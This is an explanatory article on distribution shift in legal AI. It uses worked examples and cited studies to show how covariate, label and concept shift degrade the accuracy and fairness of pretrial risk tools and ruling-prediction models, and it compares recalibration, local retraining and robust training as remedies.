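# Distribution Shift and Stress-Testing in Legal AI

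## Court-facing models and the people they were trained on

Courts in many countries use statistical and AI systems to help with decisions. Some estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again. Others sort appeals by legal issue, predict rulings, or draft text for a judge. These are all court-facing models, meaning that their output about a person or case reaches a judge or someone advising a judge. Developers build each model from records of earlier people or cases, which make up its training population. The people before the court today may differ from that population in age, offence, place or year, and the law that applies to them may have changed. Any such difference is a distribution shift. A shift can make a model less accurate even when its code has no faults, and the model's output looks the same as before.

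### What courts use now

A risk assessment instrument uses facts about a person to estimate their chance of rearrest, reoffending or missing court. A current example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts consult when deciding whether and how to release someone before trial. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Implementing the PSA*, a page from the programme that supports the tool, lists four states that use it statewide (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and many counties. El Dorado in California and Guilford in North Carolina joined in 2026.

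Text models work from documents instead of a person's record. Victor, a model at Brazil's Supreme Court, suggests to clerks which common legal question each incoming appeal raises, so that the court can apply an existing ruling. *Courting AI* (Belli, Nunes and colleagues, 2026) reports that at its launch in 2018 Victor covered the 27 most common questions with a stated accuracy of 95%. Such a tool is attractive to a court that issued 115,563 opinions in 2024. AI Justice Atlas' *Brazil* still lists Victor among the country's tools.

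Victor classifies appeals and does not forecast who will win. Legal judgment prediction, which aims to forecast outcomes, is far more common in research than in courtrooms. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) keeps a register of court technology, mostly European. Of the 51 tools it added in 2025, two predict outcomes and 33 support decisions, according to CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026). One of the two is a Bulgarian model that learns from anonymised decisions that judges select. The whole register has four systems under prediction and 70 under decision support, according to a copy dated 19 February 2026, the Greek Ministry of Justice's *ΕΦΑΡΜΟΓΕΣ ΤΝ ΣΤΑ ΔΙΚΑΣΤΙΚΑ ΣΥΣΤΗΜΑΤΑ ΚΑΤΑΓΕΓΡΑΜΜΕΝΕΣ ΑΠΟ ΤΟ ΚΕΝΤΡΟ ΠΟΡΩΝ ΚΥΒΕΡΝΟΔΙΚΑΙΟΣΥΝΗΣ* (2026).

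*Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) cites a review that found that only 12 of 171 papers claiming to predict court decisions actually did so. Many of the others gave the model the text of the final judgment, which contains the verdict.

The newest models used in courts are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to continue a passage word by word, and so can answer questions and write drafts. Brazil's Supreme Court released one called MARIA at the end of 2024. It drafts summaries of justices' votes and of the facts in appeals, and proposes a first analysis of petitions in which a party complains that a lower court ignored a precedent. In the United States, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December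 2025. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60% had used an AI tool in their work, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily. They used AI mainly for legal research, and preferred tools inside legal databases such as Westlaw to general chatbots. Because only 22% of the sample replied, the true figures could be noticeably higher or lower.

These counts don't measure how well the tools work. CEPEJ has so far found no evidence that AI makes decisions more accurate, and it found no country that has a systematic way of measuring AI's effects.

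### From records to a risk label

To build a risk score, developers start with past cases of people whom courts released. Each record pairs the facts known at arrest, x, with what happened afterwards, y. Only released people can miss a hearing or pick up a new charge on release, so the people whom judges kept in jail tell the developers nothing about y. The developers then measure how strongly each fact goes with the outcome and give it a weight. A common method is logistic regression, which adds up the weighted facts and converts the sum into a probability:

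P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ))

Here y = 1 stands for the bad outcome, each x is a fact, and each b is a weight estimated from the records. Point scales such as the PSA's use small whole numbers as weights so that anyone can add them up by hand.

The PSA's makers looked for facts that predicted well across hundreds of American jurisdictions, according to Utah State Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*. The data covered about 750,000 cases according to one recent evaluation, and 1.5 million according to Kapoor and colleagues. In either case, the PSA's points describe an average over many jurisdictions, while a defendant appears in only one.

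Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) uses points tables to score a defendant's risk of missing court and risk of a new arrest, each on a scale of 1 to 6. A 22-year-old with a pending charge, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed hearing in the past two years would get 1 point for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 2 for the missed hearing on the missing-court table. These 4 points convert to a score of 4. On the new-arrest table, the same person would get 2 points for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, and 1 each for the conviction and the missed hearing. These 7 points convert to a score of 5. At 23, the person would have 5 points on the new-arrest table and score 4.

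To turn a score into a probability, somebody has to find out what happened to people with that score. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) does this for 10,872 felony cases in two judicial districts of New Mexico. The share who appeared in court was 90.0% at score 1, and 83.2%, 72.8%, 63.3%, 50.0% and 48.5% at scores 2 through 6. Our defendant scored 4, and about 37% of the people with that score missed court.

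Some places also convert scores into labels. Kentucky requires risk levels, so its version of the PSA uses labels such as low, moderate and high (Stanford Law School, 2019). Someone has to choose the cutoffs, because the data do not contain a point at which risk becomes "high".

In most jurisdictions, staff look up the nine facts the PSA uses in local databases, and software can then produce a report for the court. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* tells each jurisdiction to write its own matrix matching scores to release conditions. These steps separate the training records from the judge, who weighs the report along with everything else and may depart from it.

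Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Core Requirements* (2022) restricts the tool to the people its makers developed it for, adults whom police have arrested and jail staff have booked, and whose cases are still open. This rule excludes people already serving a sentence, for instance, but it doesn't prevent use of the tool in a new county or a new decade.

### Three ways the cases can change

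In statistical notation, P(x) is the mix of inputs, P(y) is the overall frequency of each outcome, and P(y|x) is the chance of an outcome given the inputs. All three can differ between the training cases and the new cases.

**Covariate shift** changes P(x) but not P(y|x). Most places use the PSA to score both misdemeanour and felony defendants, but Bernalillo County in New Mexico at first scored only felony defendants. A felony-only caseload may include a larger share of defendants with long criminal records. If people with a given record behave as before, each person's estimate stays right, but the average risk rises and the model more often scores the kinds of defendants for whom it may have had few training examples. Moving a tool abroad also changes the mix of people it scores, as when the Dutch probation service adopted OxRec, a tool built on data about Swedish prisoners.

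**Label shift** changes P(y). In its strict form, people with each outcome look the same as before, and there are simply more or fewer of them. Suppose 20 in 100 defendants miss court. Of those who miss, 60% have missed a hearing before; of those who appear, 20% have. By Bayes' rule, someone with an earlier missed hearing has a risk of

(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.20) = 43%.

Now the court starts sending text reminders and only 10 in 100 miss. If the 60% and the 20% hold, the same person's risk is

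(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25%.

So P(y|x) has changed too, but only because the outcome became rarer. Kapoor and colleagues cite a real case from a 2019 article, in which violent reoffending in Cook County, Illinois, was ten times rarer than in the national data used to build the PSA.

**Concept shift** changes P(y|x). The same facts now point to a different outcome, and a change in the outcome's overall frequency does not fully explain the difference. An amended statute is the clearest example, and New Mexico may offer another. An earlier study of Bernalillo County, summarised by Severson and colleagues, found almost no correlation between the PSA's age factors and new arrests. In the two districts of the 2025 study, age was the strongest predictor of new arrests. The two studies measured this differently, so the contrast is only suggestive, but a fixed two points for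 being under 23 cannot suit both findings.

The table gives a simple illustration of each kind of shift over time, between places and between types of case.

| | Time | Place | Case type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, P(x) | Police stop arresting for minor drug possession, so the remaining defendants have longer records | A city's tool moves to a rural county with older defendants | A tool built on all arrests scores felony defendants only |
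| Label shift, P(y) | Text reminders halve the number of missed hearings | Violent rearrest is much rarer in one county than in the national data | Tax appeals succeed half as often as the appeals in the training data, though winning and losing briefs read as before |
| Concept shift, P(y given x) | Parliament amends a statute and the same facts now lose | Two states attach different consequences to the same conduct | A late filing ends a civil appeal, while a criminal court may excuse it |

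Real-world changes rarely happen one at a time. A new bail law can alter who gets arrested, how many are released and how they behave, all in the same month.

### Good ranking, wrong risk

AUC measures how well a score ranks people who had an outcome, such as missing court, above people who didn't. Suppose two defendants with scores of 5 and 3 missed court, and three with scores of 4, 2 and 1 appeared. There are six ways to pair a defendant who missed court with one who appeared, and the one who missed has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Ties count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In New Mexico, the PSA's AUC was 0.713 for missed hearings and 0.678 for new arrests, but only 0.584 for its violence flag.

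A tool is calibrated if its stated risks match how often the outcome occurs. If it puts 100 people at 20%, about 20 of them should go on to have the outcome. Halving every probability a calibrated tool produces would leave its AUC unchanged, because the order of the people would stay the same, but every stated risk would be too low.

Label shift causes much the same damage. AUC compares a random person from one outcome group with a random person from the other, so it does not depend on the relative size of the groups. In the text-reminder example, a tool that used only whether someone had missed an earlier hearing would have an AUC of 0.70 both before and after the reminders, but it would still assign a 43% risk to people whose risk had fallen to 25%.

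Something like this may be happening in New Mexico. For missed hearings, Severson and colleagues found AUCs of 0.704 in the First District, which includes Santa Fe, and 0.700 in the Thirteenth. Yet 65.0% of defendants appeared in the First and 78.9% in the Thirteenth. Part of the gap reflects higher scores in the First, where the average among all defendants assessed was 3.15, compared with 2.66 in the Thirteenth. Appearance fell by about eight percentage points per step of the scale, so this half-step difference would explain perhaps four of the fourteen points. Most of the rest probably arose because people with the same score appeared at different rates in the two districts. The study can't confirm this because it doesn't report rates by score for each district, and Severson and colleagues warn that case types and local practice may also differ. But because the Thirteenth supplied 76%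 of the cases, a Santa Fe judge who took the pooled 63.3% as the local appearance rate for a score of 4 would probably be too optimistic.

Models that sort or predict rulings need a measure other than accuracy, because one outcome is often much more common than the other. Suppose a court dismisses 90 of 100 appeals and allows 10. A model that always answers "dismissed" is right 90% of the time, but it is useless because it finds none of the successful appeals. A second model that finds 6 of the 10 successful appeals and wrongly marks 6 of the dismissed ones as successful is also right 90% of the time.

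Macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each outcome, distinguishes the two models. An outcome's F1 is twice the number of correct hits, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false alarms and the misses. The first model has an F1 of 0.95 for dismissals and 0 for successes, so its macro-F1 is 47 on a scale of 100. The second has 0.94 and 0.55, which average to 74. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues several benchmarks that use macro-F1, including one built on Swiss court decisions. Fairness tests on court texts compare macro-F1 across groups.

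### Why a random held-out test misses shift

Developers usually shuffle their records, train a model on, say, 80% of them and test it on the other 20%. This can detect a model that has merely memorised its training cases, but it cannot detect distribution shift, because shuffling gives both parts the same P(x), P(y) and P(y|x), apart from chance differences.

In the text-reminder example, a developer with 100,000 records from before the reminders holds out 20,000 at random to test the model. The model predicts a 43% chance of missing court for people who missed an earlier hearing, and 43% of those people in the held-out records did miss court. This result is correct for the court as it was before the reminders, but the court has since changed. Holding out more records would only make the result more precise for that earlier period. Victor's 95% has the same limit if it came from a test of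 this kind, because a legal question that the court first took up in 2019 could not have been among the test cases in 2018.

It is hard to know which cases were held out of a large language model's training, since developers seldom publish the training text. Posner and Saran (2026) point out in *Judge AI* that a published case and its outcome may already be in a model's training data. They tested GPT-4o on a war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had altered for an experiment.

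Sorting test questions by date can expose memorisation. Kapoor and colleagues describe a user who gave the original GPT-4 easy problems from a programming contest site. The model solved all ten from before 2021, the year its training data ended, but none of ten recent ones, probably because it had memorised the older solutions. It would have scored full marks if tested only on a random sample of the older problems.

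## How a change in cases produces uneven errors

A shift can make a model much less accurate for some groups, such as women, an ethnic minority or the residents of one region, while barely changing its overall accuracy. Errors can become uneven across groups in four main ways: a group's mix of cases changes, its outcome rate changes more than another group's, a fact no longer predicts outcomes for that group as it used to, or someone starts recording a fact differently.

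### A group's mix of cases changes

Suppose a model that predicts rulings is right in 84% of criminal cases but only 56% of public-law cases, which are disputes between people and the state. For both city and rural residents, cases are split evenly between the two types, so the model is right 70% of the time for each group. Then an immigration office opens in the city, and appeals against its decisions raise the public-law share of city cases to 80%. Over the same period, the public-law share of rural cases falls to 40%.

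City: 0.20 × 84 + 0.80 × 56 = 61.6%

Rural: 0.60 × 84 + 0.40 × 56 = 72.8%

The model is unchanged and is as accurate as before on each type of case, but an accuracy gap of 11.2 points has opened between the two groups. The gap equals the difference in the groups' shares of criminal cases (40 points) times the difference in the model's accuracy on the two types of case (28 points), so it would vanish if either difference were zero. If the groups are the same size, overall accuracy has dropped by only 2.8 points, while accuracy for city residents has dropped by 8.4.

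This is covariate shift, in opposite directions for the two groups. An auditor who compared city and rural residents within each type of case would find no gap. That would be a useful clue to the cause, but city residents would still get more wrong predictions than before. The remedy is a better model of public-law cases.

A change in the relative sizes of the groups, by contrast, can change a model's overall rate of positive predictions without changing the gap between the groups. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, give the example of a model that makes a positive prediction for 80% of one group and 40% of another. As the second group grows from 0% to 100% of the population, the overall rate falls steadily from 80% to 40%, but the gap stays at 40 points.

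### Outcome rates move apart

Suppose two groups used to reoffend at the same rate, 26%, and a crude tool predicts that rate for everyone. Group A's rate then rises to 30% and group B's falls to 10%. Among 1,000 people, with 800 in A and 200 in B, 240 + 20 = 260 now reoffend, which is exactly the total the tool predicts. A check on the total would find nothing wrong, although the tool understates the risk of group A by 4 percentage points and overstates that of group B by 16. It predicts 32 too few reoffenders in A and 32 too many in B, so the errors cancel in the total, but the error per person is four times as large in B because B is a quarter of the size of A.

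Real tools distinguish between people within a group. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study what happens to such tools when label shift strikes each group by a different amount. They assume that the reoffenders in each group still look like that group's earlier reoffenders, and likewise for the people who don't reoffend. If p is a group's reoffending rate, then

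share flagged = p × (share of reoffenders flagged) + (1 − p) × (share of non-reoffenders flagged).

Suppose a tool flags 60% of future reoffenders and 20% of everyone else as high risk in both groups. The table applies these percentages to the rates above.

| | Both groups before | Group A now | Group B now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending rate | 26% | 30% | 10% |
| Reoffenders flagged | 60% | 60% | 60% |
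| Non-reoffenders flagged | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Everyone flagged | 30% | 32% | 24% |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 51% | 56% | 25% |

Nearly every row in the table corresponds to a fairness definition that researchers use. The model still satisfies equalized odds, which requires it to flag the same share of reoffenders in each group and the same share of non-reoffenders, and equal opportunity, which requires only the first of these. It now misses demographic parity, which requires the same share of all people to be flagged in each group, by 8 points. It misses predictive parity, which requires flagged people in each group to be equally likely to reoffend, by 31 points. A judge who reads "high risk" on a report relies on predictive parity, but people with that label are now more than twice as likely to reoffend in one group as in the other.

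The same arithmetic lies behind the best-known dispute over a risk assessment instrument. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool used in Broward County, Florida. It reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. The developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true. With PPV for the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR for the shares of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged and of reoffenders missed,

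FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR).

In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so the first factor is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If a flag were equally reliable for both groups and missed equal shares of reoffenders, Black defendants who didn't reoffend would be flagged about 1.6 times as often as white defendants who didn't. Chouldechova compared two groups at one time, but the formula also applies to one court before and after a shift. A tool that met both fairness standards while the groups reoffended at equal rates must fail at least one once the rates differ.

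### A fact stops predicting for one group

Suppose a county's risk tool adds two points to a defendant's score for a recently missed hearing, as the PSA's missing-court table does. A free bus then starts running from an outlying town to the courthouse. People there who used to miss hearings because they had no car now turn up as often as their neighbours with clean attendance records. The tool still adds the two points, so it overstates their risk, while a missed hearing predicts as well as before for people in the rest of the county.

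This is concept shift in one group only, and it is harder to repair than a change in the group's outcome rate. Lowering every score in the town would correct the town's average, but it would also lower the already correct scores of people with clean records. The model has to weight that one fact differently for people in the town.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) discusses such differences under the term "subgroup validity." Its main example is that a woman is usually less likely to become violent later than a man with a similar record, so a tool that ignores sex overstates women's risk. For this reason, some jurisdictions, including Wisconsin, use separate tools for men and women. The difference exists without any shift, but a shift can make it matter more. If a tool was trained mostly on data about men and more women now come before the court, more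 people receive an inflated score.

Evidence that a link has changed over time for one racial group in a court is harder to find. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) concluded that a risk score does not fully account for racial differences in how soon people reoffend. A fact that predicts differently by race could produce this result, but so could uneven policing or unequal conditions after release.

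### A record starts to mean something else

A model cannot detect a change in what a recorded number counts. If a court's new software logs every rescheduled hearing as a missed one, defendants who often reschedule, perhaps because they work shifts or care for children, get extra points even though their behavior hasn't changed. Those who never reschedule are unaffected. Definitions also changed when Dutch probation used OxRec, the tool built in Sweden.

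In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied what happened when a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital was moved from a university hospital to one serving poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new patients. The variable most closely tied to the loss was the number of earlier emergency visits, which the two hospitals extracted from their records differently. Once the researchers corrected the extraction, they no longer found a significant subgroup loss from the change in inputs. The fault was in the data feed, so retraining would have been the wrong first step.

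The meaning of the recorded outcome can also change. Most tools use arrest as a stand-in for crime, and Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offence, particularly minor drug use. If police move patrols into one neighbourhood, its measured reoffending rate rises even if nobody there behaves differently. A tool evaluated against arrests could then appear to understate the residents' risk, and the obvious correction would raise their scores. Predicting arrests for violent offences reduces this problem, since researchers believe those records are less distorted. The data would still be incomplete, however, because courts see outcomes only for the defendants they release.

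### Finding which change did the damage

These changes can produce the same fall in accuracy, so the fall alone doesn't reveal its cause. Singh and colleagues split it into two parts. Let Z₀(x) be the model's average error on cases with facts x in the old setting, Z₁(x) the same in the new setting, and E₀ and E₁ averages over the old and new cases. Then

change in error = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀].

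The part in round brackets is the change in error from seeing different cases, and the rest is the change from different outcomes in cases with the same facts. For the city residents above, error rose from 30% to 38.4%. All 8.4 percentage points come from the different mix of cases, because the model's error on each type of case stayed the same. For the town with the new bus, the added error comes from different outcomes in cases with the same facts.

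An average can hide a bad result in one subgroup, so their method searches for subgroups where performance fell by more than a chosen tolerance. In one test, they trained a model on census data from Nebraska to predict who has public health insurance, then used it in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7% overall. It fell by 19.4% in a subgroup covering 50.6% of the Louisiana data, partly because people with the same facts had different outcomes in the two states.

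They then compared two ways to repair the model. Retraining the whole model raised its AUC in Louisiana from 0.692 to 0.730. Updating it only for the affected subgroup, and only for the demographic facts the method had identified, raised the AUC to 0.748. The confidence intervals overlap, so the narrower update's advantage is uncertain, but full retraining made predictions worse in some other subgroups.

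### When fairness carries over

Whether a fairness property survives a shift depends on which parts of the data stayed the same. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions with a causal graph, in which each variable is a point and arrows run from cause to effect. Another point, S, stands for the setting, old or new. An arrow from S to a variable means that the variable's distribution has changed even after allowing for its other causes. Missing arrows imply that some relationships are the same in both settings, and these relationships determine which fairness properties carry over if the model is unchanged. The table applies these conditions to a risk tool.

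| Property | What must stay the same | A change it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for people with the same facts | The chance of each outcome given the facts | A group's mix of cases changes |
| Equal shares flagged (demographic parity) | The mix of facts within each group | Only the sizes of the groups change |
| Equal error rates (equalized odds) | The facts of reoffenders, and of non-reoffenders, within each group | Outcome rates move apart |

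A property can also still hold while the tool gets worse. When the bus starts running, the facts on file in the town don't change, so the tool flags the same people and the shares flagged stay the same, but the flags are wrong more often.

If a condition fails, the next thing to know is how far a gap could grow. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, derive worst-case limits, on the assumption that someone can say in advance how large the shift in each group might be. For covariate shift and demographic parity between two groups,

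new gap ≤ old gap + Σ √( β(1 − β) × Var(ω) ).

The sum runs over the groups. β is the share of a group that received a positive prediction in the old data, and ω is how common each kind of case is now, divided by how common it was in the old data. Suppose the ruling model predicted a win in half of each group's cases. For the city, ω is 0.4 for criminal cases and 1.6 for public-law cases, so the variance of ω is 0.36 and the city's term is 0.30. The rural term is 0.10, which brings the sum to 0.40, so the gap could grow from zero to at most 40 points. It would reach 40 points if the model predicted a win in every criminal case and no public-law case, because its share of predicted wins would fall to 20% in the city and rise to 60% in rural areas.

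The limit is simpler for label shift. Each group adds the size of the change in its outcome rate, multiplied by the difference between the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders flagged. For groups A and B in the table, the limit is 0.04 × 0.40 + 0.16 × 0.40 = 0.08, which matches the 8-point gap there. The limit equals the gap because the two groups' outcome rates moved in opposite directions. If both rates had risen, the gap would have been smaller than the limit.

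The formula implies that label shift can move the gap most for a tool that separates reoffenders from non-reoffenders well, and not at all for a useless tool that flags both at the same rate. In a related result, Asiaee and Aryan prove that a tool with any predictive value cannot flag equal shares of two groups both before and after their outcome rates change, unless the two changes are in one particular ratio. Setting new cutoffs for each group can restore equal shares. In their simulation, this cut the gap in shares flagged from 0.106 to 0.020 and lowered accuracy by about two points, but the gap in error rates grew from 0.029 to about 0.15.

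All of these results assume that only one thing has changed. Chen and colleagues warn that their limits do not simply add together when covariate shift and label shift occur at once. Schrouff and colleagues found such compound shifts in both of the medical settings they examined. They trained a model on American patients to recognise skin conditions, and its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 points. On patients in Colombia, the gap was 12.86 points. None of the conditions in the table held, because the Colombian patients were older, some skin conditions were more or less common than among American patients of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed.

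Their other model predicted long stays in intensive care, and they moved it from general units to cardiac ones. They also tried a standard fairness correction, which adjusted the predictions so that error rates matched across age groups. In the general units, the correction cut the accuracy gap between age groups from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, it widened the gap from about 7 points to 11.4. A new bail law can also cause a compound shift, so a fairness correction fitted to last year's defendants could fail in the same way.

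The causal method has its own limits. The researchers have to draw the graph before they can test it, and with a small sample they may miss a real arrow. They also can't test variables that nobody recorded, such as the reason for admission in the intensive-care data.

### What happened in US census data

The largest experiments on fairness under shift come from outside the law. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) built prediction tasks from an annual survey of American households, with data for every state from 2014 to 2018. The main task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year from ten facts such as age, occupation and hours worked. Income is known for everyone in the data, so the task is much cleaner than predicting reoffending.

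Researchers trained a model on data from one state and tested it on the other 49. Accuracy and the fairness gaps between racial groups could rise or fall by very different amounts. A model adjusted to meet demographic parity in its training state often failed to meet it in other states. The adjustment also reduced accuracy, by less than one percentage point in some states and nearly five in others.

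Time had a different effect. A national model trained on 2014 data lost some accuracy by 2018, but its gaps in equal opportunity and demographic parity stayed nearly constant. Models adjusted for fairness in 2014 also kept their small gaps.

Ding and colleagues left open why fairness was steadier over time than across states. Chen and colleagues offer part of an answer. They tested the same data for signs of each kind of shift and found that states differed mostly in the inputs, above all race, while the changes from 2014 to 2018 were mostly in the outcome. The change over time makes sense, since a fixed threshold of $50,000 gets easier to pass as wages rise. Label shift doesn't change the gap in equal opportunity, so theory predicts that this gap will stay steady. The same isn't guaranteed for demographic parity, where the gap did widen by 2018 in some of the state-level models that Chen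 and colleagues tested with sex as the group.

Later work mostly confirms that moving a model to a new place causes problems. *Context matters for fairness* (Ghodsi, Alani and Ntoutsi, 2022) found that models trained on data from one state typically had larger racial gaps in error rates in other states than a model trained on data from the whole country. Fairness corrections reduced the gaps in other states too, but the state models still did worse than the national one, and their results varied more. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) trained models on Californian insurance data and tested them in eight states. Three standard fairness methods did about as well as an ordinary classifier in every state. A new method had the smallest gaps in equal opportunity in every state, but it predicted less well in Florida, Georgia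 and Texas, where far fewer people have public coverage.

The unevenness of errors can change over time even when the estimates stay the same. In *Fairness Drift*, Liu (2026) studied property tax in Cook County, Illinois, where officials estimate each home's value and keep that figure until the next reassessment. They had long valued cheaper homes too high relative to their sale prices. In the southern suburbs in 2017, a home 2.7 times as expensive as another was assessed at a 37% smaller fraction of its price. Over the next few years, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest neighbourhoods and rose by about a quarter in the most expensive. This reduced the gap from 37% to 32% before any assessments changed.

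Prices for different groups had changed at different rates while the estimates stayed the same, much as in the example of groups A and B, except that here the change made the system fairer. The county's new machine-learning model roughly halved the unfairness between cheap and expensive homes in Chicago in 2021. In the southern suburbs in 2023, the same model made no detectable difference, partly because price changes had already reduced some of the unfairness. Prices in the fastest-rising neighbourhoods had also just stalled, so the new values there were too high from the day they took effect.

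## Four views on what to do about it

Researchers disagree about what a court should do when its tool was built on cases from elsewhere. Some would keep the tool and correct its numbers. Others would build a new one from local records. Machine-learning researchers have proposed ways to train a model to perform better when cases change. Critics of prediction want courts to use such tools much less or not at all.

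### Keep the tool and correct its numbers

The case for keeping a well-studied tool starts with the rarity of the worst outcomes. *Towards a More Evidence-Based Risk Assessment for People in the Criminal Justice* (Fazel, Sariaslan and Fanshawe, 2022) gives a rule of thumb that developers need at least 10 outcomes, such as new violent offences, for each predictor they try out, and at least 100 more to test the finished tool on different people. All three researchers helped to develop or test OxRec, the tool that Dutch probation adopted from Sweden. *Predicting Violent Reoffending in Individuals Released From Prison in a Lower-Middle-Income Country* lists OxRec's 14 predictors, which include age, sex, earlier violence, drug use and neighbourhood deprivation. Under the rule, a tool of that size needs at least 140 outcomes to build and another 100 to test.

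A small court may wait decades to see 240 defendants convicted on new violent charges. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) reports that 0.7% of defendants in Kentucky received a new violent charge within six months that led to a conviction. At that rate, 240 such outcomes would take about 34,000 cases. When the research organisation Policy Research checked the PSA in Pennington County, South Dakota, it used 4,570 cases from three and a half years, which would include about 32 violent convictions at Kentucky's rate. That is too few to build a violence score, or even to test one properly. The argument is weaker for missed hearings, which are far more common.

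A large sample from elsewhere helps only if the patterns in it also hold in the new place. Fazel and colleagues point out that age and sex are consistently the best predictors of repeat offending. This may be why OxRec ranks people fairly well in very different countries. Its AUC was 0.76 in its first test on new people in Sweden. *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England* reports AUCs of 0.71 in England, 0.70 in Tajikistan and 0.68 in the Netherlands. The ranking was somewhat worse abroad but still useful. England's own violence tool has an AUC of 0.72, which suggests that building a tool locally would have improved the AUC very little, although the two English figures may come from different samples.

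Estimates of the level of risk transfer less well to new places, and the remedy is recalibration, which adjusts a model's output to match local outcome rates while keeping the weight it gives to each fact. Staff run the tool on past local cases, compare its estimates with what people went on to do, and shift the estimates to fit. Fazel and colleagues complain that earlier studies of risk tools usually skipped this comparison. They cite a review of the HCR-20, a tool common in forensic psychiatry, in which people rated "high risk" were violent at annual rates ranging from 5% to 100%, a range so wide that a judge could learn almost nothing from the label.

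The PSA's designers also chose breadth, drawing on hundreds of jurisdictions. Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Research* describes how researchers use a community's own records to test how well the scores predict, then repeat the test by race and gender. Advancing Pretrial's *Why It Matters* acknowledges that localising the PSA could improve its predictions and reduce statistical bias at a given site, and announces a study of the question by the research institute RTI International.

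People who hold this view do not want a score to decide a case. Fazel and colleagues describe OxRec as a support for professional judgement, and the UNM Institute for Social Research warns in *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* against letting the PSA replace case-by-case judgement.

### Build a new tool from local records

Recalibration cannot fix a tool if the facts it uses predict outcomes differently in the new place. Wang, Han and colleagues therefore argue for retraining, which estimates all of a model's weights again on new data. They built models on records from Kentucky and from Broward County, Florida, and found that models built on one place's records predicted less well in the other. Nearly all of their simplest Florida models used age, but none of the simplest Kentucky models did.

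They expect such differences because places vary in their laws, policing, prosecution and social services. Places also change over time. In New York State, the average age of people arrested rose by two years between 1990 and 2010, and studies of several kinds of crime found that young people were offending less. Tools such as the PSA had stayed in use for years without an update.

Software can now choose which facts a tool uses and how many points each is worth, so rebuilding a tool takes less work than it once did. The rebuilt tool can also be simple enough for a person to read. On the Kentucky data, the best readable models, which were sets of charts or long points tables, had AUCs within about one percentage point of those of the best complex models. The shortest tables, with at most five facts, did somewhat worse. A court would therefore give up little accuracy by choosing a model whose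 arithmetic a defendant can check. Defendants scored by COMPAS cannot check its arithmetic because its developer keeps the full formula secret.

Wang, Han and colleagues concede that a county may lack the cases and analysts for this work, and suggest that state agencies do it instead. They also raise the possibility of adjusting a general model with a small amount of local data, which would fall between retraining and recalibration.

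But local records can be out of date too. The Kentucky data ran from 2009 to 2018, and the state changed its rules on risk assessment during those years. If a court drops the older cases, its data is more current but covers fewer defendants.

### Train for the worst-served group

Recalibration and retraining both need outcomes from the new setting. Another line of research tries to prepare the model before the change arrives. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all records, so a group that supplies 5% of the records has little influence on the model. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) use group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which minimises the error of whichever group currently has the highest error by giving that group more weight as training goes on.

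The ruling model's accuracy for city residents fell from 70% to 61.6% as public-law cases came to make up most of their caseload. Suppose robust training had instead produced a model that was right in 70% of criminal cases and 66% of public-law cases. Its accuracy would have started slightly lower, at 68%, but fallen only to 66.8%. As long as accuracy within each type of case stays the same, no mix of the two can push the robust model below 66%, which is its worst-group performance, or its score on the group it serves least well. This protection doesn't require a forecast of how the mix will change.

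Sagawa and colleagues reported gains of 10 to 40 percentage points in worst-group accuracy on two image tasks and one text task, while keeping average accuracy high. To get these gains, they had to stop the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, because a network that makes no errors on its training cases has no worst group to improve, even if it does badly on new cases from one group.

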